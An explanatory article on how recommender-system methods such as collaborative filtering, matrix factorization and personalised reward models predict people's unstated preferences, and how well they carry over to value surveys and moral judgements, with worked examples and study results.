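# What recommender systems teach about predicting unobserved human values

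## Predicting what a person has not told us

A recommender system is software that estimates how much a person would like something they have not tried, and uses the estimate to decide what to show them. Streaming services, online shops and news feeds all use them. The estimate usually draws on the few opinions the person has given and the far larger number that other people have given. The arithmetic does not depend on what the opinions are about, so researchers have started to use the same methods to fill in missing survey answers on questions such as assisted dying, or whether family should come before a career. It is much less clear whether the methods work as well on these questions, or fail in the same ways.

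Prediction starts with a rating matrix, a mostly empty table with a row for each person and a column for each item or question. The example below uses invented ratings from 1 to 5, and it is much smaller and has fewer gaps than a real matrix.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 4 | – | 4 | 2 |
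| Dan | 4 | 4 | 1 | – | 1 |

A stranger could sensibly guess that Ana would give film E a 4 or 5, even though the column's average is 2.7. Ben, who like Ana liked film A and disliked film B, gave E five stars. Carla, whose ratings run opposite to Ana's, disliked E. Dan agrees with Ana about A but not about B, so his rating of E doesn't help predict hers.

The same table could hold answers to questions about values instead of film ratings. Column A could be "Assisted dying should be legal", column E could be "Family should come before a career", and the columns between them could be similar questions, with the numbers running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The guess about Ana stays the same. She probably puts family first, because Ben does and Carla doesn't. We can't tell from the table whether that guess deserves as much trust as the one about the film.

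Some survey datasets already record many people's answers in a table. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) uses the latest wave of the World Values Survey, which interviewed 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories. The survey data has a row for each participant and a column for each question. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) uses a matrix of 68,846 people by 3,699 survey questions, reduces each answer to negative or positive, and predicts the missing answers as a recommender would.

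### Other people, item features and demographic groups

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's missing entries from their known entries and those of other people. It needs no description of the items and works the same way whatever the entries mean. *Predicting computational reproducibility of data analysis pipelines in large population studies* (Barghi, Scaria and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a table of brain-imaging files, where each entry recorded whether a file came out differently when the software ran on another operating system. With more than half the table known, the paper's best method for choosing the known entries gave over 95% accuracy. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because most files had the same entry for every subject.

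Content-based prediction instead uses features of the item, such as a film's genre and cast or the wording of a question. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) gives the simple example of a "kill file", a list of words that a reader of online discussion groups never wants to see again. A content-based system can judge an item that nobody has rated, which pure collaborative filtering cannot. But it can use only the recorded features, while human readers also respond to quality or authority. With enough ratings, the features may add little. Entrants in the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, could use outside information about the films. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that none of the top teams did, and suggests that the ratings were numerous enough to carry the same information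 already.

Researchers usually predict answers to value surveys from demographic group. The task in *WorldValuesBench* is to predict a person's answer from their attributes. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a compact version with three attributes: continent, residential area and education level. That version gives two urban African graduates the same prediction, no matter how differently they answered the other questions. Collaborative filtering can tell them apart as soon as their answers differ, without knowing where they live.

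### The weighted average

The stranger's reasoning about Ana turns into a formula quite directly. Resnick and colleagues first compute how strongly each other person's ratings correlate with the target person's, over the items both have rated. The correlation, a number between −1 and 1, becomes that person's weight *w*. The prediction for person *a* on item *i* is then

$$\hat r_{a,i} = \bar r_a + \frac{\sum_u w_{a,u}\,(r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)}{\sum_u |w_{a,u}|}$$

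where *r̄* is a person's average rating, and the sum runs over everyone *u* who has rated the item. Each of them contributes the distance between their rating of the item and their own average.

In the table, Ana's average rating is 3, and Ben, Carla and Dan each also average 3 on the films they share with her. Ben's correlation with Ana is 0.87, Carla's is −0.87 and Dan's is 0. Ben rated film E two stars above his average. Carla rated it one star below hers, which raises the prediction because her correlation with Ana is negative. Ana's predicted rating for film E is 3 + (0.87 × 2 + 0.87 × 1) / (0.87 + 0.87) = 4.5.

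Because predictions use distances from each person's own average, ratings from someone who only gives 3 to 5 stars can help predict those of someone who only gives 1 to 3. For moral questions, this would help with people who avoid the ends of the scale. Three shared films are far too few to establish that Ben and Ana are alike, though, so practical systems pull a similarity weight towards zero when it is based on little overlap.

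Item-based filtering applies the same idea to items rather than people. It predicts Ana's rating of film E from her ratings of the films whose ratings across the whole population most resemble E's. Matrix factorization, another family of methods, replaces these direct comparisons with a short list of inferred numbers for each person and each item.

These predictions assume that people who agreed before will agree again. Resnick and colleagues recognized that two readers might agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so they kept a separate matrix for each discussion group. The same concern applies to values, since knowing that two people agree about assisted dying may do little to predict whether they agree about family and career.

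We can predict a person's missing answer from their other answers only if answers to different questions constrain one another. *Sample completion, structured correlation, and Netflix problems* (Coregliano and Malliaris, 2025) proves a version of this for tables of likes and dislikes with entries erased at random. The result depends on how large a square block, *m* people by *m* films, the possible tables in a domain can fill in every conceivable way. If there is a largest *m*, an algorithm can complete a big enough table from any fixed fraction of its entries, with as small a share of errors as one likes. If *m* has no limit, no algorithm can guarantee this. The paper's simplest example is a world in which everyone likes exactly one film. One visible "like" determines the rest of that person's row, and filling a row that shows none with "dislike" produces at most one error. Real people's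 preferences are far less orderly, and the blanks they leave aren't random.

### Tastes, personal values and moral judgements

The same number in a cell can stand for different attitudes. A taste is a liking, and people mostly tolerate others who don't share it. A personal value is something a person treats as important in how they live, such as security or achievement. Questionnaires try to measure that importance. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) describes the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people to rate the importance of 57 items, and the Rokeach Value Survey, which asks them to rank 36 values. A moral judgement is a verdict that something is right or wrong, normally for everyone, including people who disagree. People who hold such a view with conviction experience it as a fact about the world. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* notes that they also resist weighing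 it against costs and benefits.

*Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* uses the legalisation of marijuana to show how people can hold the same position for different reasons. One person supports it because they enjoy the drug. Another has adopted the view of most people around them. A third believes that prohibition is wrong, and is as sure of this as that 2 + 2 = 4. All three would rate legalisation a 5, so collaborative filtering treats them as identical on that question and gives them equal weight when predicting someone else's answers. Similarly, Ana could agree that "Family should come before a career" as a plan for her own life or as an opinion about how parents in general ought to behave, without having to say which.

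### The answer, the choice and the considered judgement

Suppose Ana would tick "agree" on the family question, but would take a job abroad if offered one, and after a month's thought would decide that the answer depends on how old the children are. A predictor designed for one of these responses will get the others wrong.

A person's reported answer is what they would say if asked, and their choice is what they would do. Economists call evidence of these stated and revealed preferences, respectively, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that recommender systems collect both. Commercial systems mainly predict choices. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry has largely dropped explicit ratings because past behaviour better predicts whether people will do what platforms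 want, such as click, buy and stay on the site.

People's answers to moral questions can differ greatly from their choices. *Virtual Morality* starts from the trolley problem, in which most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. These answers are about imaginary cases, and *Beyond Trolleyology* calls the evidence that they predict actual moral behaviour "rather mixed". However, many of the studies measured both the answer and the behaviour only once, which makes a weak link hard to detect.

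A considered judgement is the answer a person would give after adequate information and reflection. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) makes a similar distinction for preferences, adding that the person should have a good range of options and enough self-control. Its example is the many people who complain about how heated online debate has become but still click on the posts that inflame it. The considered judgement seems the best of the three targets for an adviser or proxy to predict. It also has the least data, because each answer can take hours of a person's work, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues observe in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018).

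### Testing a prediction

Researchers usually test a recommender system by hiding some of the answers people gave, having the system predict them from the rest, and comparing its predictions with the hidden answers. This is a fair test of how well the system predicts recorded answers, but it doesn't measure how well the system predicts answers people never gave, because there is nothing to compare those predictions with.

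For ratings on a scale, the usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 0.5, 1 and 2 stars give an RMSE of 1.32, higher than their average of 1.17, because squaring gives large errors more weight. For yes-or-no answers, a common score is AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive answer above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

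Either number means little without a baseline, and the baseline to beat is the item's average. For example, if 90% of people agree on one survey question and 10% agree on another, a predictor that gives everyone the question's average has an AUC of 0.90 when the two questions are pooled and ties get half credit. Yet it has no information about any individual, and its AUC within either question is exactly 0.5. High accuracy on a set of moral questions can arise in the same way, because large majorities give the same answer to some of them.

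The field has developed partly by trying to beat such averages. GroupLens, which Resnick and colleagues built in 1994 for Usenet discussion groups, predicted how each reader would rate an article on a scale of 1 to 5. The four participants in a pilot of an earlier version found that the predictions became useful after a start-up period. In October 2006 Netflix released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers, with no rating for 98.8% of the possible customer-film pairs. It offered a million dollars to the first entrant to cut the RMSE of its own system, Cinematch, by 10%. More than 50,000 people entered. The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, submitted its entry in July 2009. The entry blended many models and reduced the error by 10.06%, from 0.9525 to 0.8567.

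Feuerverger and colleagues collected the scores of simpler methods, which give context for that figure. The numbers come from several held-out sets that Netflix designed to be similar.

| Prediction | RMSE in stars |
|---|---|
| The average of all ratings | 1.1296 |
| The person's average | 1.0688 |
| The film's average | 1.0528 |
| Both averages combined | 0.9841 |
| Cinematch | 0.9525 |
| Nearest neighbours (a similarity method) | 0.9174 |
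| Prize winner | 0.8567 |

Three years of work by thousands of people reduced Cinematch's error by just under a tenth of a star. A single crude adjustment for how generously each person rates films accounted for about a third of the reduction in error between predicting each film's average rating and using the winning system.

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) treats a rating as the sum of four parts: the film's common appeal, the person's generosity, the match between that person and that film, and the noise of the occasion. The film's average rating and the person's average rating capture the first two. Only the match is personal in the sense that matters for values, and a production system can be surprisingly bad at predicting it. The researchers studied 551 cases in which members of the film site MovieLens predicted their rating of a film they hadn't seen and later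 rated it. For pairs of films that a member later rated differently, the site's predictions put the two in the right order 56% of the time, compared with 62% for the films' average ratings. The sample is small enough for that gap to be chance, and most of the films came from the site's top hundred for the member, where its predictions hardly differ. Still, the result gives little sign that the site's predictions captured personal taste. The researchers' own recommenders reached 64 to 67%. The members' guesses reached 72%, though their lead over those recommenders could also be chance. The members were clearly better at predicting the size of the rating. Their guesses correlated 0.69 with the later rating, compared with at most 0.59 for any machine.

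Models can predict some of what is particular to a person's views, but where it's possible to ask the person, it is hard to predict more accurately than by asking. Someone asked whether they will like a film has to forecast an experience, whereas their answer to a moral question is more or less the thing we want to predict, unless we want to know what they would think after reflection.

No method can eliminate prediction error, because people do not always give the same answer twice. Jasberg (2017), in *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize*, had people rate the same items several times and found that their ratings changed. He argues that the ratings varied enough that some of the top rankings in the Netflix contest may have been due to luck. The winner's RMSE was 0.856704 and the runner-up's was 0.856714. The rules counted only four decimal places, so the two teams tied, and the prize went to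 the one that had submitted twenty minutes earlier.

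## How latent factors predict missing ratings

Matrix factorization infers a short list of numbers, called latent factors, for each person and each item, and predicts a high rating where the two lists match. Yehuda Koren, Robert Bell and Chris Volinsky, members of the team that won the Netflix Prize, described the method in a 2009 article, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. Researchers who personalise AI systems still cite it.

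The prediction for person *u* and item *i* is

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

where *μ* is the average of all ratings. The offset *b<sub>u</sub>* is how far the person tends to rate above or below that average, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is how far the item's ratings tend to lie above or below it. The lists *p<sub>u</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* hold the factors. Their dot product multiplies the two first numbers together, then the two second numbers, and so on, and adds up the results.

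Suppose the average answer in a value survey is 3.0. Eva tends to answer 0.2 higher than average, and one question tends to get answers 0.4 lower, so these offsets alone would predict 2.8. Eva's factors are (1.0, −0.5) and the question's are (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product, the model's estimate of the match between person and item, is 1.0 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.6 = 0.5, which raises the prediction to 3.3.

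The method also compresses the table. Netflix's table had about 8.5 billion cells. With 50 factors per customer and 50 per film, the method would predict every cell from about 25 million numbers, a quarter as many as the ratings used to estimate them.

### Fitting the factors

Nobody decides in advance what the factors stand for. A program usually starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

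$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} (r_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,i})^2 \;+\; \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

The first part is the squared error, summed only over ratings that people gave. If the program treated blanks as zeros, nearly all of the Netflix data would be invented. The second part is a penalty on large factors. With 50 factors, the program can fit a person's three ratings perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which give wild predictions for everything else. The penalty favours fits with small factors, which give less extreme predictions. Researchers choose the penalty's strength, *λ*, and the number of factors by testing different settings on ratings hidden from the program.

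One way to reduce the total is to alternate between people and items. With the items' factors fixed, finding each person's factors is an ordinary regression with an exact solution. The program solves it for every person, then fixes the people's factors and solves for the items', and repeats until the factors barely change.

The other common method takes many small gradient steps, often one rating at a time. Suppose Eva's real answer is 4, so the prediction of 3.3 was 0.7 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the program adds 0.07 to both offsets. It also adds 0.07 times the question's factors to Eva's, and 0.07 times Eva's old factors to the question's. Eva's factors become (1.056, −0.458), the question's become (0.87, 0.565), and the prediction rises to 3.6. The penalty, which this example leaves out, would also pull the numbers slightly towards zero.

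Neither procedure is sure to find the best factors, because multiplying two sets of unknowns creates many solutions where the program can get stuck without reaching the best one. Where it starts can therefore matter. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, started from a standard decomposition of the observed table, and their results varied much more between runs when they started from random numbers. But Bergner, Halpin and Vie (2023), in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering*, found that random starts worked about as well as careful ones for their models of test answers.

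### What recovery requires

The method can fill in a table only if a few factors account for most of the pattern in it. In a table with one factor and no offsets, every row is a multiple of every other row. If Ana's two answers are 2 and 3, and Ben's first answer is 4, Ben's second must be 6, so three cells determine the fourth. With two factors, a block of two people by two questions can contain any numbers, so three cells don't constrain the fourth. It takes eight cells of a three-by-three block to determine the ninth. Each extra factor requires more answers per person and per question.

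People also need to have answered some of the same questions. Suppose half the people answer only questions 1 to 10, and the other half answer only questions 11 to 20. We could double the factors of everyone in the first half and halve the factors of questions 1 to 10. Every prediction we can check would stay the same, but the first half's predicted answers to questions 11 to 20 would double (again ignoring offsets). Collecting more answers from each half to the same ten questions wouldn't help, but having a few people answer questions from both sets would.

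The answers also have to be spread across the table, because a model can't estimate the factors for a question nobody has answered, however full the other columns are. The random erasures in Coregliano and Malliaris's theorem leave the remaining answers spread out, but the gaps in real data may not.

### Rotation and the meaning of factors

The data don't determine the factors themselves, so we can't safely give a factor a name such as "tradition" based on the questions that score highest on it. If we draw Eva's factors and the question's as two arrows and turn both clockwise by about 37 degrees, Eva's factors change from (1.0, −0.5) to (0.5, −1.0), and the question's from (0.8, 0.6) to (1.0, 0). The dot product is still 0.5 and the prediction is still 3.3. Turning every arrow in the model by the same angle changes none of the predictions. It doesn't change the lengths of the arrows either,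 so the penalty is the same for both versions.

Suppose a researcher names the first factor "tradition" and the second "compassion". Before the rotation, Eva strongly favours tradition and is mildly against compassion, and the question involves both. After it, she mildly favours tradition and is strongly against compassion, and the question does not involve compassion. Both descriptions of Eva predict the same ratings, so no rating could show which is right, and a factor can predict well without being a value that anyone holds.

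Without the penalty, we can apply any invertible matrix to one set of factors and its inverse to the other without changing any prediction, as Shenfeld and colleagues note. This allows stretching and skewing the factors as well as rotating them. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that a suitable matrix can make a single factor look as similar as you like to any named concept. They interpret only what stays the same under every such change, which is the complete scoring rule that the model gives to a person or to the population.

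Researchers can still try to name factors, with mixed results. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label each factor from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". But they had built their simulated users from seven attributes of this kind, so correct labels existed. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples of the same six concepts, then turned each set into a direction in the reward model's internal space. For "repetition", the two directions were partly opposed, even though both sets of examples looked correct.

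Another option is to change the training so that it produces readable components. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained a model with five scoring components and a router that weights them according to the prompt. With ordinary training, the router gave all five nearly equal weight whatever the prompt. The researchers then penalized the model for spreading the weight and for having components whose scores agreed. The share of each component's top prompts that came from a single subject area rose from 61% to 85%, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. The clearer components were also easier to recombine for new preferences. But the subject areas were academic questions, professional questions, cooking and fiction, so none of the readable components is a value.

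### Item response theory

Psychologists and exam designers use nearly the same equation to measure traits, under the name item response theory. For a yes-or-no answer, Bergner and colleagues write it as

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. Eva's offsets and dot product add up to 0.3, which gives a 57% chance of a yes. A model with only the offsets is called the Rasch model. When it is applied to an exam, a candidate's offset represents their ability and a question's offset represents how easy it is. Other versions replace the person's offset with one or more factors. In a value survey, a question's offset would measure how readily people agree with it, and its factors would measure how strongly agreement depends on each trait.

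A recommender's designer wants good predictions from the equation and may not care what the factors mean, whereas someone developing a questionnaire wants the factors to be traits and may never predict a missing answer. So psychometricians have to deal with rotation explicitly. With two traits, they need four constraints to fix the factors. Requiring the traits to be uncorrelated and each to have a standard deviation of 1 provides three. The fourth restricts the questions, and researchers typically choose it to make the result interpretable. A measured trait therefore depends partly on the researcher's decision, which the researcher has to defend with the content of the questions and with evidence from outside the table.

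Outside evidence can be useful even when latent factors have no names. Bergner and colleagues fitted 20 factors to homework from a large online course and could not interpret them in the usual way. But they found that the factors helped predict which homework problems students would look up during an open-book exam.

Psychometricians are also more cautious about estimating every person's factors together with every item's, as the procedures above do. If each person answers only a few questions, adding people also adds unknowns, and the item estimates can stay biased however large the sample gets. The usual remedy is to average over the possible trait values instead of estimating one for each person. Bergner and colleagues accept the simpler joint procedure because it is fast and they judge models by their predictions. That choice is reasonable for filling in missing answers, but less so for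 telling people what their values are.

### Personalised reward models

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers, and developers train the system to produce answers that score highly. Usually one reward model serves everybody. If half of its users prefer formal answers and half prefer casual ones, it learns to treat the two about equally and suits neither half. A personalised reward model scores answers as a particular person would. Many have the form

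$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

where *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer. The *φ<sub>k</sub>* are reward functions that all users share, and the weights *w<sub>u,k</sub>* belong to the person. This is the dot product again, with the weights as the person's factors and the shared rewards as the item's. No table could have a column for every text an AI system might write, so a neural network computes the item's factors from the text. It can do this for an answer that nobody has seen before.

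People usually choose between two answers instead of rating them. The Bradley-Terry formula turns scores into the probability of a choice:

$$P(u \text{ prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2)\big)$$

Suppose the shared rewards measure brevity and warmth. Answer A scores 1 for brevity and 3 for warmth, and answer B scores 2 and 1. Someone who gives brevity a weight of 0.7 and warmth a weight of 0.3 has a total of 1.6 for A and 1.7 for B, and so has a 48% chance of choosing A. With the weights reversed, the totals are 2.4 and 1.3, and the chance is 75%. Fitting the model means finding the weights and shared rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable.

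Only the difference between the scores affects the fit. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) note in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. Someone who picks the less offensive of two offensive answers leaves the same record as someone who picks the better of two good ones. For moral questions, that is a serious loss of information compared with a rating.

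The best-known methods differ mainly in how they represent a person. LoRe (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) both use the weighted sum. *PAL* (2024) instead gives each person an ideal point and ranks answers higher the closer they are to it. VPL, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), uses one neural network to summarise a person's past choices and another to score answers using that summary.

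| Method | What represents the person | How an answer gets its score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Weights that are never negative and add up to 1 | Weighted sum of shared rewards |
| PReF | Weights that can be positive or negative | Weighted sum of shared rewards |
| PAL | An ideal point, mixed from a few shared prototypes | Closeness to the ideal point |
| VPL | A list of numbers inferred from past choices, with its uncertainty | A neural network combines the list with the answer |

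These methods overlap. Bose and colleagues show that one version of PAL is a special case of the weighted sum. Whether weights can be negative can matter more than the differences between methods. If they can't, a single shared reward ranks answers the same way for everyone, so people who want opposite things need two opposite rewards. Eldagla and colleagues showed this with simulated people whose preferences were opposed. With one shared reward, LoRe was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing, while their own method, which allows negative weights, was right 89% of the time. LoRe caught up when it had two shared rewards.

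The methods also need different data. PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of answers. The PRISM dataset, which has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on their conversations with language models, was not collected that way, so Shenfeld and colleagues added choices made by language models simulating users. Other researchers fit PRISM directly and rely on the network to identify similar texts, so the overlap between people depends on how well the network does this.

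### Does the personal part help?

Early results on PRISM were promising for personalisation, but later ones have mostly not confirmed them. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices each method predicted correctly, averaged over people in the training data and people outside it. The 2026 figures come from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026). The two studies used different underlying language models, so only figures in the same column are directly comparable.

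| Method | Bose and colleagues, 2025 | Lee and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 64.9 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | – | 61.8 |

LoRe's lead in 2025 came at least partly from a formatting error. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code formatted rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen answers as plain text, so a model could pick the chosen answer from the punctuation. When they formatted both alike, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model it started from. They report that the LoRe team attributed the published figures to this bug. Lee and colleagues' method, which represents each person as a range of possible preferences, beats the shared model, but by less than two points.

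Eldagla and colleagues also directly tested how much the personal part contributed. They took 200 people from a second dataset, Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. They split each person's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation, fitted both, and then set all the deviations to zero. This changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The common part beat the general-purpose reward model by three points, so the gain came from learning what these people shared.

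A null result like this could mean the method is too weak to detect personal preferences. To check, the researchers planted an artificial preference in PRISM's data, with two groups wanting opposite things, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. This showed there was enough data to find a strong, simple preference, but the method could still have missed weaker or more complicated ones. Accurate prediction also didn't guarantee that the method had identified a person's preferences. In tests on simulated people with known preferences, it gave about half of them a scoring rule closer to someone else's true preferences than to their own.

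The evidence in favour comes largely from simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each simulated user two built-in traits. After 20 answers from a new user, PReF scored 85%, VPL 80% and PAL 61%. In their small study with 28 volunteers, the volunteers chose PReF's tailored answers over GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This is encouraging, but the volunteers didn't compare these answers with ones tailored to someone else, so some of the gain may have come from changes most people would like.

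*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on pairs of answers that are both generally good, but only one of which meets the user's own criteria. VPL chose correctly 58 to 67% of the time, depending on the topic, and PAL 49 to 51%. The test is harsh for both methods because the dataset has only one question per user and the researchers had to adapt the methods to it.

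### When users differ enough

The model has to learn the shared rewards from users' choices. If no one in the data cares about a dimension, no choice depends on it, and the model can get it wrong without any error showing up. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this into a condition that the users' weights must together span every direction in the shared rewards that could change which answer is best for someone.

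Users' weights can differ without spanning all the dimensions. Three users with weights (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) all differ, but we can't learn anything about the second reward from their choices. Two users with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) are enough to cover both rewards. The condition always holds when the weights span all the dimensions. It doesn't require users from different demographic groups, and a demographically varied sample could fail to meet it.

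Kang measures success by regret, the difference in a person's own reward between their best answer and the recommended one. If users are diverse enough to meet the condition, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate keeps its total regret within a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, total regret for any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kang therefore describes user diversity as both necessary and sufficient for efficient learning. In a simulation with ten users and ten dimensions that met the condition, regret built up early and then levelled off.

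This result depends heavily on assuming that the weighted sum is the true form of people's preferences, and that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin under every model the learner considers. The margin seems to make the necessity half of the result nearly empty. If two models give all the users almost the same scores, and both have the margin, they must recommend the same answers, so a mistake that no user's choices reveal can't make those users' recommendations worse. Consistent with this, Kang's theorem for learning from a fixed dataset requires only the margin and some technical conditions, and doesn't separately require diversity.

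Diversity matters more for people who aren't in the data. The theorem measures regret over a fixed set of users, and someone who joins later may care about a dimension that all of them ignored. Even for the original users, it guarantees good recommendations but not meaningful factors, because rotating the shared rewards and the weights together doesn't change any recommendation. It is also uncertain whether real preference data satisfies the condition. If personal deviations are as hard to detect as Eldagla and colleagues found, the recorded choices mostly reveal one shared direction and little about the others, including any that only a minority cares about.

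## How well value and moral judgement data fit the method

Matrix factorization works only if people's answers follow a few shared patterns, but people's choices between AI responses have so far revealed little beyond what most people prefer. Value surveys deal directly with subjects on which people disagree, so missing survey answers might be easier to predict.

### Reasons to expect structure, and to doubt it

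The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed the Schwartz Value Survey, arranged ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, such as universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (care for those close to you). Values on opposite sides, such as universalism and power, tend to conflict.

A perfect circle would need only two latent factors. Suppose value *k* sits at angle *θ<sub>k</sub>*, and a person's priorities peak at angle *φ<sub>u</sub>* with strength *a<sub>u</sub>*. Measured from the person's own average, their rating of the value would be

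$$a_u\cos(\varphi_u-\theta_k) = (a_u\cos\varphi_u)(\cos\theta_k) + (a_u\sin\varphi_u)(\sin\theta_k)$$

The right-hand side is a dot product, with two numbers for the person and two for the value. If Eva's priorities peak at universalism with a strength of 1.5 points, she should rate power, on the opposite side of the circle, 1.5 points below her average, and a value a quarter of the way round at her average. A few ratings would be enough to estimate the rest. But Schwartz derived the circle from correlations across many people, and any one person can depart from it. The circle also describes abstract values, and someone's position on assisted dying may not follow from those.

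Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, makes a similar prediction about moral judgements. It traces them to a few concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with liberty added later. Someone who condemns one act as impure should tend to condemn others for the same reason.

Collaborative filtering depends on being able to predict a person's other opinions from one of them. The political scientist Philip Converse found less encouraging evidence for this in his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Positions on different domestic issues had an average association of 0.53 among candidates for Congress in 1958, but only 0.23 among the general public, where 1 would be perfect. Converse concluded that most people's political opinions are only loosely related, and that many people made up their answers on the spot.

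Later researchers disputed how much of this looseness is in people's minds. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vaguely worded questions add noise, which weakens the correlations between answers. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that averaging many questions on one subject gives a much more stable measure of opinion. Averaging helps to estimate someone's general position, but it doesn't remove the noise from a single answer we have to predict. Robert Lane's *Political Ideology* (1962), based on long conversations with fifteen American men, suggests that people connect their beliefs in their own ways. If so, someone could be consistent and still be hard to predict from other people's answers.

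Recent American data also show loose connections between answers to different questions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 US adults answer the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The average correlation between two questions, ignoring sign, was 0.12.

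At that level, one answer accounts for only 1.4% of the variation in another, but many answers together can account for much more. Twenty questions that each correlate 0.12 with the target question, and not at all with one another, would together account for 29%. If they also correlated 0.12 with one another, much of their information would overlap, and they would account for only 9%. We can't tell from the average correlation which case we are in, so we have to try filling in the answers.

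### Filling gaps in value surveys

Golubovikj, Kavšek and Tkalčič (2022), in *Answers in the World Values Survey*, compared collaborative filtering with the methods survey researchers normally use for missing answers. They used 84,638 people's answers to 274 questions, collected in 57 countries between 2017 and 2021. They hid between 10% and 50% of the answers and predicted them in five ways, separately for each country.

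| Method | Type | How it fills a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average or most common answer | Standard (baseline) | Gives everyone in the country the same answer |
| Nearest neighbours | Standard | Combines the answers of people who answered other questions similarly |
| Regression | Standard | Predicts each question from the other questions |
| Item-based filtering | Collaborative filtering | Uses the person's answers to similar questions |
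| Matrix factorization | Collaborative filtering | Infers factors, then corrects each question's estimates with a decision tree |

Overall, collaborative filtering did about as well as the standard methods. On questions with an ordered scale, item-based filtering did as well as nearest neighbours but worse than regression. Matrix factorization had a larger squared error than both standard methods. After the researchers rescaled all these answers to run from 1 to 3, its predictions were off by about 0.4 on average, equivalent to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

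Matrix factorization did better on questions with two or three unordered options. Guessing the country's most common answer was hard to beat on accuracy for these questions, because large majorities often agreed. So the researchers relied mainly on the F1 score, which also reflects how well a method finds the less common answers. Factorization had the best F1 score of the five methods, which matters if we care about people who disagree with most of their country.

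The tie is less surprising than it sounds, because nearest-neighbours imputation is essentially collaborative filtering, and regression also uses links between questions. The result is still evidence against the hope that recommender methods would find structure that survey researchers had missed.

The test also left out the conditions in which recommender methods are most useful. With half the answers hidden, each person still had about 137 answers left, whereas Netflix's table was almost entirely empty. Splitting the data by country also left only about 1,500 people per table on average. The split does make the test more relevant to individuals, since a method can't raise its score by predicting that one country is more religious than another. Golubovikj and colleagues also note that they tried only simple versions of collaborative filtering, and that recommenders usually work with ratings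 on a single scale.

At least for tastes, prediction depends on both the number of answers and the answer scale. In *Simple Surveys*, Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019) asked about 50 people per survey to judge street scenes, artworks or animal GIFs. With as few as eight answers per person, matrix factorization did better than chance at predicting which of two items that person would choose. Ratings on a continuous slider predicted individual choices best, and yes-or-no answers predicted them poorly. This is a reason to be cautious about reducing answers about values to negative or positive, as *AI-Augmented Surveys* does.

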